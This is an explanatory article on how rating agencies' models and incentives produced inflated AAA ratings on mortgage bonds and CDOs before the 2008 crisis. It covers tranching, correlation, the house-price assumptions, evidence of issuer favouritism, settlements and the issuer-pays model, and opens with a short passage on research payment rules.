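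The FCA allowed joint payments from 1 August 2024 and extended the option to managers of pooled funds in May 2025. In the EU, Directive 2024/2811 abolished the €1 billion limit, and member states had to apply the change from 6 June 2026.

Under both changes, clients see much more than they did before 2018, so the old system has not simply returned. British managers who choose joint payment must set a research budget, check that they are paying reasonable prices and tell clients what they spend. EU managers must assess the quality of the research every year and tell clients which payment method they use.

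Managers may still be slow to switch. Most had absorbed the cost of research, so joint payment would mean asking clients to resume paying for it. Managers who do switch will no longer pay for research themselves. If European forecasts improved because managers were careful with their own money, some of that improvement could disappear.

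## How could a rating model turn risky mortgages into AAA bonds?

Banks turned risky mortgages into AAA bonds by arranging for some investors to take the first losses, which protected the rest. To rate the protected bonds, agencies had to estimate the chance that enough borrowers would default together to use up the protection. Their estimates relied heavily on data from years when American house prices were rising. When prices fell across the country, few AAA bonds backed directly by mortgages missed payments, but most of the AAA bonds that banks had built in 2006 from the riskier parts of other mortgage bonds failed.

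Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage bonds between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. It also rated $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are bonds backed by other bonds or loans. Moody's gave its top rating to 90% of the mortgage bonds and 84% of the CDOs by value, whereas fewer than 1% of corporate bond issues are rated AAA.

### Pooling and tranching

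A bank pools a large number of mortgages and transfers them to a company that exists only to hold them. This company sells bonds to investors and pays them from the homeowners' monthly payments. The bank divides the bonds into ranked groups called tranches. Investors in the top tranche get their money first and earn the lowest interest rate, while those at the bottom get whatever is left. If every investor owned an equal share of the pool instead, every bond would be as risky as the average mortgage.

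The Commission gives the proportions of a typical deal, which also determine how much the pool must lose before each tranche suffers.

| Tranche | Share of the bonds | Starts to lose when the pool has lost | Worthless when the pool has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| AA and A | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| BBB | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| BB and unrated | 2% | 0% | 2% |

If the lender recovers half of what it is owed whenever a borrower defaults, 40% of the loans (by value) would have to default before AAA investors lost anything. So a safe bond could plausibly come out of a pool of risky mortgages.

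A CDO repeats the process. The bank buys tranches of many mortgage bonds, pools them and issues new tranches against the pool. In the Commission's example, all the bonds in the pool are rated BBB, but 76% of the new bonds are AAA, 14% are AA or A, 6% are BBB and 4% are unrated. Banks could then pool tranches of CDOs in the same way to create a "CDO-squared". *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) found that banks largely failed to sell the lower-rated tranches of CDOs to investors and recycled them into other CDOs instead.

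### What a AAA rating meant

Moody's limited the expected loss on a AAA bond to $16 per $1 million. Fitch's CDO model took its default probabilities from the historical record of corporate bonds. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces the model's figures.

| Fitch rating | Chance of default within ten years |
|---|---|
| AAA | 0.19% |
| AA | 0.89% |
| A | 1.85% |
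| BBB | 3.74% |
| BB | 13.53% |
| B | 27.67% |

About one in 500 AAA bonds should therefore default over a decade. Telling a 0.19% risk from a 0.89% risk takes a lot of data, even for ordinary companies. But agencies could at least rate companies one at a time, without asking whether they would all fail together, while a tranche's risk depends heavily on whether the mortgages behind it default together.

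### Two bonds and their correlation

Coval and his colleagues explain this with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and issues a junior tranche, which loses its $1 if either bond defaults, and a senior tranche, which loses its $1 only if both do.

If the bonds default independently, the senior tranche's risk is 10% × 10% = 1%. Otherwise it depends on the default correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent bonds and 1 for bonds that always default together:

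ρ = (chance that both default − 0.1²) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9)

Rearranging this gives:

chance that both default = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

| Default correlation | Senior tranche's risk | Junior tranche's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two tranches' risks always add up to 20%, because tranching moves risk between investors without removing any. If the correlation rises from 0 to 0.2, the senior tranche's risk nearly triples, even though neither bond becomes riskier. An agency that judged both bonds perfectly could therefore still badly misjudge the senior tranche's risk if it misjudged the correlation.

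Adding more bonds makes the top tranche safer if the bonds default independently. With three such bonds, the most senior of three tranches has a 0.1% risk of default. If these are ten-year risks, a bank could start with three bonds that Fitch would rate about BB+, just below investment grade, and turn a third of the pool into a bond safer than the average AAA bond.

Re-tranching can also produce a safer bond if defaults are independent. A junior tranche from the two-bond deal has a 19% chance of loss. A new senior tranche backed by junior tranches from two such deals loses money only if both fail, which happens 3.6% of the time.

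### The Gaussian copula

A real pool contains far more than two loans or bonds, and the agency needs the probability of every possible level of losses. For CDOs, Moody's, S&P and Fitch all used software based on the Gaussian copula, a standard way to simulate defaults that are correlated. In its simplest form, it gives each bond a random score:

score = √r × M + √(1 − r) × Z

M is the state of the economy, which is the same for every bond, and Z is the bond's own luck. Both come from a bell curve centred on zero, and r sets how much the economy matters. A bond defaults if its score falls below a cutoff, which the agency chooses to match the bond's default probability. For a 10% probability, the cutoff is −1.28. The computer draws new scores thousands of times and records how often the losses reach each tranche.

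Take r = 0.2 and bonds with a 10% risk. In an average economy (M = 0), about 7.6% of them default. In a bad one (M = −2, and it gets worse than that about one time in 44), about 33% do. The copula can therefore produce waves of defaults, but their size depends on r, which the agency has to supply. (r is the correlation between scores, not between defaults. Here an r of 0.2 corresponds to a default correlation of only about 0.08.)

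Moody's rated some CDOs without knowing which bonds they would hold, because the manager hadn't finished buying them. It modelled each pool as a set of identical bonds with the average rating and other characteristics that the manager had promised to maintain.

### One assumption about house prices

The probability of default and the correlation both depend on house prices, so one mistake about prices can spoil both. Suppose 5% of the mortgages in a pool default if national house prices rise, and 25% default if they fall. If an agency puts the chance of a fall at 2%, it will expect:

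98% × 5% + 2% × 25% = 5.4% of the mortgages to default

If the true chance is 20%, it should expect:

80% × 5% + 20% × 25% = 9%

Correlation rises even more. A fall in prices leaves many homeowners owing more than their homes are worth at the same time, so those who can't keep up their payments can't easily sell or refinance. Assume that borrowers default independently of one another once we know which way prices went. Then the default correlation between any two mortgages is:

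ρ = chance of a fall × chance of a rise × (25% − 5%)² ÷ [average default rate × (1 − average default rate)]

This gives a correlation of about 0.015 if the chance of a fall is 2%, and about 0.078 if it is 20%. Going from 2% to 20% raises the expected number of defaults by two-thirds and makes the correlation about five times as large.

If lenders recover half of each defaulted loan, a large pool loses about 2.5% when prices rise and 12.5% when they fall. A tranche that starts to lose money when the pool has lost 10% is therefore safe if prices rise and takes losses if they fall, so its risk is the chance that prices fall. Over ten years, a 2% risk is about what Fitch's figures imply for an A rating, while a 20% risk is well into junk. Adding more mortgages wouldn't reduce this risk, because a bigger pool only evens out the bad luck of individual borrowers.

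The problem is worse for a CDO. Suppose a bank pools two of these tranches, from different sets of mortgages, and sells a senior tranche that loses money only if both fail. If the agency treats them as independent, it calculates the risk as 2% × 2% = 0.04%, which is comfortably low enough for a AAA rating. But both fail when national prices fall, so the true risk is still 2% and the second round of tranching has not reduced it.

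Defaults that cluster in this way also make a AAA tranche a different kind of investment from a AAA corporate bond, even when both ratings are right. A company can fail in a boom because of its own mistakes, but a senior tranche fails almost only in a slump, when its owner's other investments are losing value too. Coval and colleagues compare buying a senior tranche to selling insurance against economic disaster, and argue that investors earned too little for taking on the risk.

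### What the agencies put into their models

From about 1996 to late 2006, Moody's rated subprime mortgage bonds (backed by pools of loans to borrowers with poor credit) by first estimating the pool's average loss. It used features such as the borrowers' credit scores and the size of each loan relative to the home's value. In one of its examples, raising the average loan by 10% of the home's value increased the expected loss from 2.96% to 4.76%. Moody's also multiplied its estimate by a factor for the lender's quality, which could raise or lower the estimate.

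It then assumed that possible losses followed a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of bad outcomes, and narrowed the curve for pools spread over many regions. This makes sense if housing slumps are local. Finally, it calculated each tranche's expected loss:

expected loss = sum of (probability of each pool loss × the part of that loss that reaches the tranche)

In 2003 Moody's introduced a more elaborate model for mortgages to borrowers with better credit. It simulated each loan under 1,250 scenarios for interest rates, unemployment and house prices. House prices rose by about 4% a year on average across these scenarios. Some scenarios may well have included falls, but a model built around steady growth will produce a severe national slump only rarely, if at all. Moody's began using a similar model for subprime loans only in late 2006, when house prices were already falling.

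Fitch's model seems to have been especially dependent on rising house prices. Coval and colleagues quote a 2007 speech by Robert Rodriguez, chief executive of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, about a conference call with Fitch that March. Fitch reportedly said that its model assumed prices would rise each year by a low or middle single-digit percentage. The model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would fail completely if they fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. Fitch reportedly added that a 2% decline might hurt even AA or AAA tranches. This is one investor's account of the call, but the answers he reports are very specific.

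The historical data were also a poor match for the new loans. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there was little record of how such loans performed in bad times. Borrowers were getting riskier too, borrowing more relative to the value of their homes and providing less proof of income.

Agencies rated CDOs without re-examining the underlying mortgages. Moody's used the existing rating of each bond in the pool to set the bond's default probability and the share of its value that investors would recover if it defaulted. If that rating was too high, the CDO model started from the wrong numbers. Agencies based the correlations between types of bonds on historical data and assumptions. A committee then voted on the final rating and could depart from the model's result.

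The pools were much less diverse than the number of bonds in them might suggest. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) examined 534 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007. On average, 70% of the bonds in them were backed by mortgages or home equity loans, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs backed by housing. About 75% of the CDOs consisted of mortgages from 2005 and 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz say one of the main causes of the disaster was that the models did not allow for defaults being correlated across the economy, though they describe their evidence for this as anecdotal.

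### How small errors grow in a CDO

The BBB tranche in the Commission's typical mortgage deal is only 3% of the bonds. It starts to lose money once the pool has lost 2%, and is wiped out once the pool has lost 5%. A CDO built from such tranches is therefore extremely sensitive to small differences in pool losses. The next table assumes that every mortgage pool behind the CDO loses the same amount, as might happen in a national slump.

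| Loss on every mortgage pool | AAA mortgage bonds lose | BBB mortgage bonds lose | The CDO's AAA tranche loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| 4% | 0% | 67% | 56% |
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If an agency expected mortgage pools to lose 2% and they lost 5%, its error of three percentage points would cost investors in AAA mortgage bonds nothing but would wipe out investors in the CDO's AAA tranche. The CDO would have protected those investors if only a few pools had gone wrong. If a fifth of the pools had lost 5% and the rest 2% or less, the CDO would have lost 20% of its assets, and its lower tranches would have absorbed the whole loss.

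Coval and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a simulation that allowed for chance. They created 40 CDOs, each backed by 100 bonds with a 5% risk of default over five years and a default correlation of 0.2. In each CDO, the junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, the mezzanine (middle) tranche took the next 6%, and the senior tranche took the rest. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it the same way. The original mezzanine tranches barely qualified as investment grade, but both the mezzanine and senior tranches of the CDO-squared qualified as AAA.

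| Change in the original bonds | Senior tranche of an original CDO | Mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|
| None | AAA | AAA |
| Default risk rises from 5% to 7.5% | Stays AAA | Falls to the BBB range |
| Default risk rises from 5% to 10% | Falls to the A range, loses 0.01% of its expected payoff | Falls off the rating scale, loses half its expected payoff |

A rise in default risk from 5% to 7.5% would barely have changed the original bonds' ratings. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6, with default risk unchanged, cut the expected payoff of the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche by a quarter.

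The simulation probably understates the danger, because it assumes that bonds in different pools default independently, whereas actual mortgage bonds all depended on American house prices. Coval and colleagues think agencies could have avoided much of the problem by treating default rates and correlations as uncertain instead of using single best guesses. This would have produced far fewer AAA bonds.

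### Downgrades and losses

Investors marked down risky mortgage bonds well before the agencies did. By 27 February 2007, an index based on the cost of insuring recent BBB subprime bonds against default had fallen from 100 to 67. Moody's and S&P began their first mass downgrades that July, and the largest wave of BBB downgrades came in October. By June 2010, Moody's had downgraded $2.5 trillion of mortgage bonds and $564 billion of CDOs. Benmelech and Dlugosz count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them AAA. The average cut in 2008 was 5.6 steps on the rating scale, compared with 1.8 for corporate bonds in the recession of the early 2000s.

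However, a downgrade is only a revised forecast, and many downgraded bonds kept paying. The Commission also counted impaired bonds, those that had missed any promised repayment of principal. Its figures for bonds issued in 2006 and rated by Moody's run to about the start of 2010.

| Original rating | Downgraded | Impaired |
|---|---|---|
| AAA mortgage bonds | About 80% | Just under 10% |
| BBB mortgage bonds | Over 90% | Over 80% |
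| AAA CDO tranches | Over 90% | About 80% |
| BBB CDO tranches | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Even impairment doesn't measure how much investors lost, because a bond that missed 1% of its principal counts the same as one that missed all of it. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) measured losses on mortgage bonds that no government-sponsored agency backed. Lenders had issued about $5.8 trillion of these bonds. By December 2013, losses were less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of the bonds' value before the crisis, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*. AAA subprime bonds did well compared with bonds in other parts of the market. The popular idea that they became worthless is mostly wrong for those backed directly by mortgages.

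It is much closer to the truth for CDOs, which Ospina and Uhlig's figures leave out. Cordell and colleagues estimated that 727 CDOs backed by such bonds, worth $641 billion when issued, would eventually lose $420 billion, or 65% of their original value. That is about ten times the loss rate on mortgage bonds. In *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis covering 735 CDOs, Barnett-Hart (2009) mainly blames the low-quality housing debt from 2006 and 2007 that banks had put into the CDOs.

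Large financial firms suffered much of the damage. By early 2009, they had reduced the recorded value of their CDOs by $218 billion, including $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG and $26 billion at Merrill Lynch. They had written down their mortgage bonds by $85 billion, although the mortgage bond market was several times larger than the CDO market. Write-downs follow market prices, which were very low in the panic, so some of this value may have recovered later.

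Even the AAA mortgage bonds failed far more often than their rating implied. Nearly 10% of those issued in 2006 were impaired within about four years, compared with Fitch's benchmark of 0.19% over ten years. But the bonds depended on the same housing market, so one very unlikely event could make many of them fail together, even if their ratings had been sound. House prices fell by 31% from their peak to early 2009, which few people had expected.

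This defence is weak for the later bonds. In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a sister company of the rating agency, forecast that national house prices would probably fall in 2007, for the first time since the Great Depression. Moody's still gave its top rating to 90% of the $119 billion of mortgage bonds it rated after its first mass downgrade, on 10 July 2007. Bonds issued in the second half of that year did about as badly as those from 2006.

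## Were the rating models' assumptions bent towards the result issuers wanted?

At least one leading agency gave CDOs better ratings than its own published standards supported, and S&P has acknowledged that business concerns influenced when it updated its CDO model. But the biggest mistake was underestimating the chance that house prices would fall across the country, and many investors made the same mistake with their own money.

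The models were wrong, as the failure of most AAA CDO tranches from 2006 showed, and the agencies' staff had discretion over many of the inputs and over the final rating. Showing that they used this discretion to favour issuers requires separate evidence.

### More AAA than the model allowed

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared an agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of its own model. The paper doesn't name the agency, but Reuters' *Raters ignored internal feedback during CDO frenzy* (2011) points out that it discusses a "scenario default rate", a term only S&P used.

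To calculate this rate, an agency first decides how often a AAA bond may fail. Fitch's limit over seven years, for example, was 0.08%. The model then simulates the pool many times and finds the level of losses that it exceeds only that often. If that level is 30%, the top 70% of the CDO can be AAA:

largest AAA share = 100% − scenario default rate

adjustment = actual AAA share − largest AAA share

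In a more detailed 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang report that the model allowed an average AAA share of 63.4%, while the actual share was 75.5%, an average adjustment of 12.1 percentage points. 84% of adjustments were in the issuer's favour. Adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the lowest model results. In the lowest fifth, the AAA share rose from 42.6% to 69.4%, while in the highest fifth it was about 85% both before and after adjustment. Banks therefore got AAA tranches of fairly similar size from very different pools.

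Griffin and Tang also checked whether the agency's model was unusual. They built their own Gaussian copula model using the agency's average figures for each pool's credit quality, correlation and maturity, and assumed that investors would recover 40% of each defaulted asset. Their results had a correlation of 0.82 with those from the agency's model, even though they lacked data on individual assets. The agency's model results had a correlation of only 0.49 with the AAA shares the agency approved. So the model was fairly standard, and factors outside it determined much of the final AAA share.

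### Could the adjustments be innocent?

Agencies said they also considered features outside the model, such as an experienced manager, insurance or an emergency line of credit. These three features explained almost none of the variation in adjustments. CDOs with more collateral relative to their debts, which should have earned larger AAA tranches, got smaller adjustments.

A separate cash-flow analysis might also have justified larger AAA tranches. It estimated the highest default rate each tranche could survive, and a tranche passed if that rate was above the scenario default rate. If strengths found at this stage explained the adjustments, CDOs that passed by a wide margin should have had the largest adjustments. In the 408 CDOs with the necessary data, Griffin and Tang found that those with wider margins had smaller adjustments.

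This test leaves one innocent explanation open. The draft uses "default" and "loss" interchangeably, but an investor who recovers 40% of a defaulted asset loses only 60% of it. Suppose the agency's model counted defaults and left recoveries to the cash-flow analysis. The average scenario default rate of 36.6% would then mean a loss of:

36.6% × 60% ≈ 22%

About 78% of the average CDO could then be AAA without any favouritism, slightly more than the actual 75.5%. Banks could also run the agencies' software themselves and design tranches that only just passed, so a large adjustment could come with a narrow margin. However, Griffin and Tang's simulation allowed for recoveries and still produced a slightly smaller AAA share than the agency's model. This suggests the agency's figures may have allowed for recoveries too, but the 12.1-point figure is still less certain than it looks.

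CDOs with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades up to July 2009. With the type of CDO, its year and other features held constant, an extra ten percentage points of adjustment raised the odds of a deeper downgrade by about 21%. If the adjustments had reflected real strengths that the model missed, those CDOs should have done at least as well as the rest. The riskiest pools tended to get the largest adjustments, which may explain part of the result, but a AAA rating is supposed to account for the pool's risk.

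### Two standards for AAA

The agency also seems to have used a looser definition of AAA than the one it published. Griffin and Tang found that before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA. This finding is harder to explain away than the adjustments, because it compares the default limit the agency entered in its model with the one it had published.

From about 1 April 2007, most new CDOs met the published standard, but the agency kept using the looser limits when it reviewed older CDOs. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. An honest mistake could explain why the agency used the wrong limits for years, but it is odd that the agency then corrected them only for new CDOs.

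The looser limits added about 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share. For tranches rated BBB or lower, the agency used stricter limits than it had published, but issuers still gained overall because AAA tranches made up about 85% of rated CDO debt.

Some of the irregularities look more like carelessness than favouritism. At each of 19 rating levels, 27 CDOs with quite different pools had the same scenario default rate, which would be nearly impossible if the agency had modelled each pool properly.

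Taking the adjustments and the looser limits together, Griffin and Tang conclude that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. (Griffin has a financial interest in this subject. Griffin and Nickerson (2020) disclose that he owns firms that consult on financial fraud, and that both of them consult on credit ratings.)

### Two groups with the same model

An agency's ratings group dealt with the banks and assigned a CDO's first rating, while its surveillance group monitored the CDO afterwards. Griffin and Tang's 2011 paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the inputs that the two groups at one agency gave to the same model. It used 355 CDOs for which the surveillance group had reported within 180 days of the first rating.

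| | Surveillance group more pessimistic | Surveillance group more optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| How closely defaults are correlated | 58.6% of CDOs | 38.9% |
| Credit quality of the pool (by at least one step) | 36.8% | 9.9% |
| Resulting scenario default rate | 59.7% | 40.3% |

The surveillance group's figures raised the scenario default rate by an average of 1.6 percentage points, from 32.5%. Under the group's assumptions, 19.7% of CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's test. The agency had not downgraded these tranches by the time of the surveillance report.

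The gap appeared even in CDOs whose pools were complete or nearly so at the first rating, so it can't be explained only by changes that incomplete pools might have undergone between the two reports. It also existed before 2007, so it was not just a reaction to the mortgage crisis. The gap in correlations was about zero in the early years of the sample and grew from 2005 to 2007.

The 19.7% figure is partly due to banks designing CDOs to just meet the limit. If a tranche barely passes, even an unbiased second estimate has a good chance of failing it. But unbiased second estimates would be higher than the first about as often as they were lower, and the surveillance group's were higher about 60% of the time.

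The surveillance group was also somewhat better at predicting downgrades. The more its correlation figure exceeded the ratings group's, the more severe the AAA tranches' later downgrades were. An average gap raised the odds of a deeper downgrade by about 9%. But the surveillance group's lower assessment of the pool's credit quality did not help predict downgrades.

Griffin and Tang attribute the gap to conflicts of interest, because the group that dealt with the banks made the more favourable assumptions. They considered whether the surveillance analysts were more skilled, but the common view was that ratings analysts had better pay and more staff. The agency could have used other assumptions, as its own staff produced less favourable ones within six months, though the comparison doesn't reveal what either group was thinking.

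### Mortgage bonds with visible risks

The evidence on ordinary mortgage bonds is more mixed. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) studied 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007, covering 12.1 million subprime and "Alt-A" loans. Alt-A borrowers had better credit than subprime borrowers but often provided little proof of income.

To avoid judging the agencies with hindsight, the researchers built a deliberately simple model of which borrowers would fall seriously behind on payments within a year. For each half-year's deals, they estimated the model using only data that ended at least three months earlier. They then compared each deal's predicted default rate with its subordination, the share of the bonds ranking below AAA.

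Ratings contained useful information, since riskier deals generally had more subordination. Adjusted for risk, ratings also became stricter between 2001 and 2004. But from early 2005 to mid-2007, loans became much riskier while subordination stayed roughly flat. After adjusting for this risk, subordination in subprime deals fell by 13 percentage points, a large drop given that it averaged about 18% over the whole period.

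In the agencies' defence, Moody's told senators that it had raised its loss estimates and the protection it required by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. Ashcraft and colleagues found that subordination had risen, but mostly before 2005, and the worst loans were made after that.

Ratings also failed to reflect risks that agencies could see in the loan data. Among deals from the same period with the same shares of AAA and investment-grade bonds, those with a 10% higher predicted default rate had 8% to 15% more early defaults. Deals with many "low-doc" loans, for which borrowers had provided little or no proof of income, did even worse. These patterns held for deals from each year between 2001 and 2007, so the crash can't explain them.

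Ashcraft and colleagues don't claim to have shown that agencies favoured issuers. Standards declined as new deals peaked, when the agencies had most to gain from lenient ratings. But the agencies may also have reacted slowly to new information, and low defaults on loans from 2003 to 2005 could have made them complacent. The theory that agencies relax standards when business is good also doesn't easily explain why ratings became stricter up to 2004, while the market was growing.

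### Internal documents, testimony and settlements

Frank Raiter headed S&P's residential mortgage ratings until he retired in 2005. According to Ashcraft and colleagues, he told senators in 2010 that S&P had developed a new version of its mortgage model that used more loans and more recent defaults, but repeatedly postponed it in 2004 and 2005 and never fully introduced it. He argued that the new model would have made deals backed by the worst loans unprofitable. In his *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), he also blamed a lack of SEC oversight.

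Other former employees of S&P and Moody's told the same hearing that managers had ignored warnings about outdated models and refused to reassess existing deals for fear of losing market share, according to Risk.net's *Committee hears of rating agency inertia as crisis built*. This testimony gives a commercial motive for the delay, which could otherwise be due to bureaucracy or a tight budget.

The internal e-mails are vivid but harder to interpret. In one that Senate investigators published, an S&P employee called the agency's approach to structured finance "inherently flexible and subjective". In another, from an SEC report, an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and said that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Griffin and Tang note that the SEC examined over two million e-mails and found only a few embarrassing ones.

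By 2007 some S&P staff saw trouble coming. One compared the mortgage crisis to "watching a hurricane" move slowly up the coast, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). The agencies still gave investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs in the first two weeks of July 2007, as the mass downgrades began, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

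The settlements with the US government are more direct evidence of motive. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In an agreed statement of facts, it acknowledged that its decisions about testing and introducing updates to its CDO model had depended partly on the effect on its business with issuers. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million to settle similar claims. It acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard than its published one for some securities without telling the public, much as Griffin and Tang had found in data from the agency they studied. Neither company admitted breaking the law, and no court ruled on the government's accusations of fraud.

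### How much can honest error explain?

The agencies had very little data on the event that mattered most, a national fall in house prices. Suppose national prices haven't fallen in 60 years, and each year has the same, independent chance of a fall.

| True chance of a fall each year | Chance of seeing no fall in 60 years | Chance of a fall in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 5% |
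| 1% | 55% | 10% |
| 2% | 30% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% |

Sixty good years are therefore compatible with a risk of anywhere from almost zero to 18% over the next decade. An analyst could honestly have settled on a low figure. But nobody could have learned from this record that a bond which fails when house prices fall has less than a 0.2% chance of failing in ten years, roughly what a AAA rating implied. *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, by Luo, Tang and Wang, also treats limited data and the difficulty of modelling as causes of CDO mispricing in their own right.

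Others without the agencies' conflict of interest also thought a crash unlikely. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, warned in 2004 about risky loans but considered a nationwide plunge in house prices unlikely. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, AIG used its own models to decide how much CDO risk to take on. It still suffered huge losses, as did Citigroup and Merrill Lynch. This is good evidence that many people sincerely believed in the AAA ratings, though the agencies may have influenced some of them.

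There is also less error to explain in the ratings of AAA mortgage bonds. Ospina and Uhlig put the bonds' average loss by 2013 at only 2.3% and call the misrating "modest".

Honest error can explain why agencies underestimated a housing crash and how closely correlated mortgage defaults would be. It can't easily explain why one agency applied two AAA standards at once, or why the group that dealt with banks made more optimistic assumptions than the group that didn't. S&P also acknowledged that business concerns affected its model updates, which honest error can't explain. Favouritism is hard to detect when data is scarce, because several assumptions may be defensible and an analyst can choose the one that best suits the issuer.

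But favouritism probably did less damage than the shared mistake about housing. Griffin and Tang's figures show that most of the failures did not occur in the types of CDO with the largest adjustments.

| What backed the CDO | Average adjustment | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly mortgage bonds | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
| Other bonds | 10.4 points | 24.0% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 14.7 points | 63.0% |
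| Company loans | 16.0 points | 30.0% |

The adjustments don't capture all the leniency, because they leave out favourable inputs to the model, and the ratings group assumed low correlations most often in CDOs backed by mortgage bonds. Still, a rough calculation suggests that stricter ratings would not have spared investors heavy losses. About 80% of the average mortgage-backed CDO was AAA. Removing the adjustment, the looser default limits and the ratings group's favourable assumptions would have cut this to about 67%. Such CDOs lost around 65% of their value, leaving 35% to repay investors. If AAA investors had received all of that, they would have lost about 48% of their money under the stricter ratings, compared with 56% under the actual ones. Stricter ratings might have helped more by making many of these CDOs too unprofitable to create.

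## Does payment by issuers inflate ratings, and have reforms changed that?

Payment by issuers probably inflates ratings, though the effect seems small for ordinary company bonds. When S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category relative to Moody's. The problem was worse for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which were hard to rate and came from a few powerful banks. Since 2008, American regulators have removed ratings from many of their rules, but issuers still choose and pay the agencies, and it isn't clear that ratings have become more accurate.

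### S&P's switch in 1974

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid only Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference as a natural experiment, studying corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

| | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | S&P's rating of the same bond |
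|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 1974 | Issuers | Investors | Lower than Moody's |
| After July 1974 | Issuers | Issuers | No different from Moody's |

Because both agencies rated each bond, neither differences between the bonds nor anything that affected both agencies' ratings equally, such as a recession, can explain the change. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. According to Jiang and colleagues, this cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

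S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

Still, the study covers only one switch by one agency, so it can't fully separate the effect of the new fees from the effects of anything else S&P changed at about the same time. It also can't show which agency's ratings were more accurate before 1974. S&P may have been too harsh then, and its later ratings may have been more accurate.

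*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues for this more favourable reading. Issuers may share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. The study found that when issuer-paid ratings were more optimistic, the companies later earned higher profits. After the agencies adopted issuer-pays, their default predictions also became more accurate and timely relative to those of an investor-paid agency.

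Both studies find that ratings rose, but they disagree about whether the rise was justified. Private information could explain higher ratings for weaker companies if S&P had previously marked them down because it knew too little about them. It less readily explains why ratings rose where fees were higher, though an agency may also work harder on a bond that earns it a higher fee. Ratings may well have become both more informative and slightly too generous, much as lenders' analysts forecast earnings more accurately than others but made overly favourable recommendations.

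### Shopping and catering

Issuer-pays can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one step too high or one step too low, independently of the others. The errors of any one agency average zero. If the issuer asks two agencies and publishes only the better rating, that rating is too low only when both agencies were too low, which happens a quarter of the time:

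average error of the published rating = ¾ × (+1) + ¼ × (−1) = +½ step

| Agencies the issuer asks | Each agency is off by 0 steps | Off by 1 step | Off by 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.75 | +1.5 |

Issuers can inflate their ratings by rating shopping, which means asking several agencies for a rating and publishing only the most favorable ones. The bias grows with the number of agencies and with how much they disagree. Investors could correct for it if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked, but before 2010 an issuer could pay a small fee to end the contract and keep an unwanted rating secret.

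An agency caters when it loosens its own standards to win business. Suppose a bank wants 80% of a CDO to be rated AAA. That share qualifies under Moody's model, but only 70% qualifies under S&P's. If S&P sticks to its model, the bank must accept a smaller AAA tranche or do without S&P's rating. If S&P caters, it finds a reason to approve 80%. Investors then see two matching AAA ratings and don't know that the models gave different results.

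In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled issuers shopping for ratings among honest agencies. They argue that ratings became badly inflated only in the 2000s, though issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s, because bonds had become more complex. Agencies give a simple bond nearly identical ratings, and the issuer publishes them all because the extra information reassures investors and raises the price. When a bond is complex enough for ratings to differ substantially, the issuer does better by publishing only the highest. Issuers may even make bonds more complex to get a wider choice of ratings.

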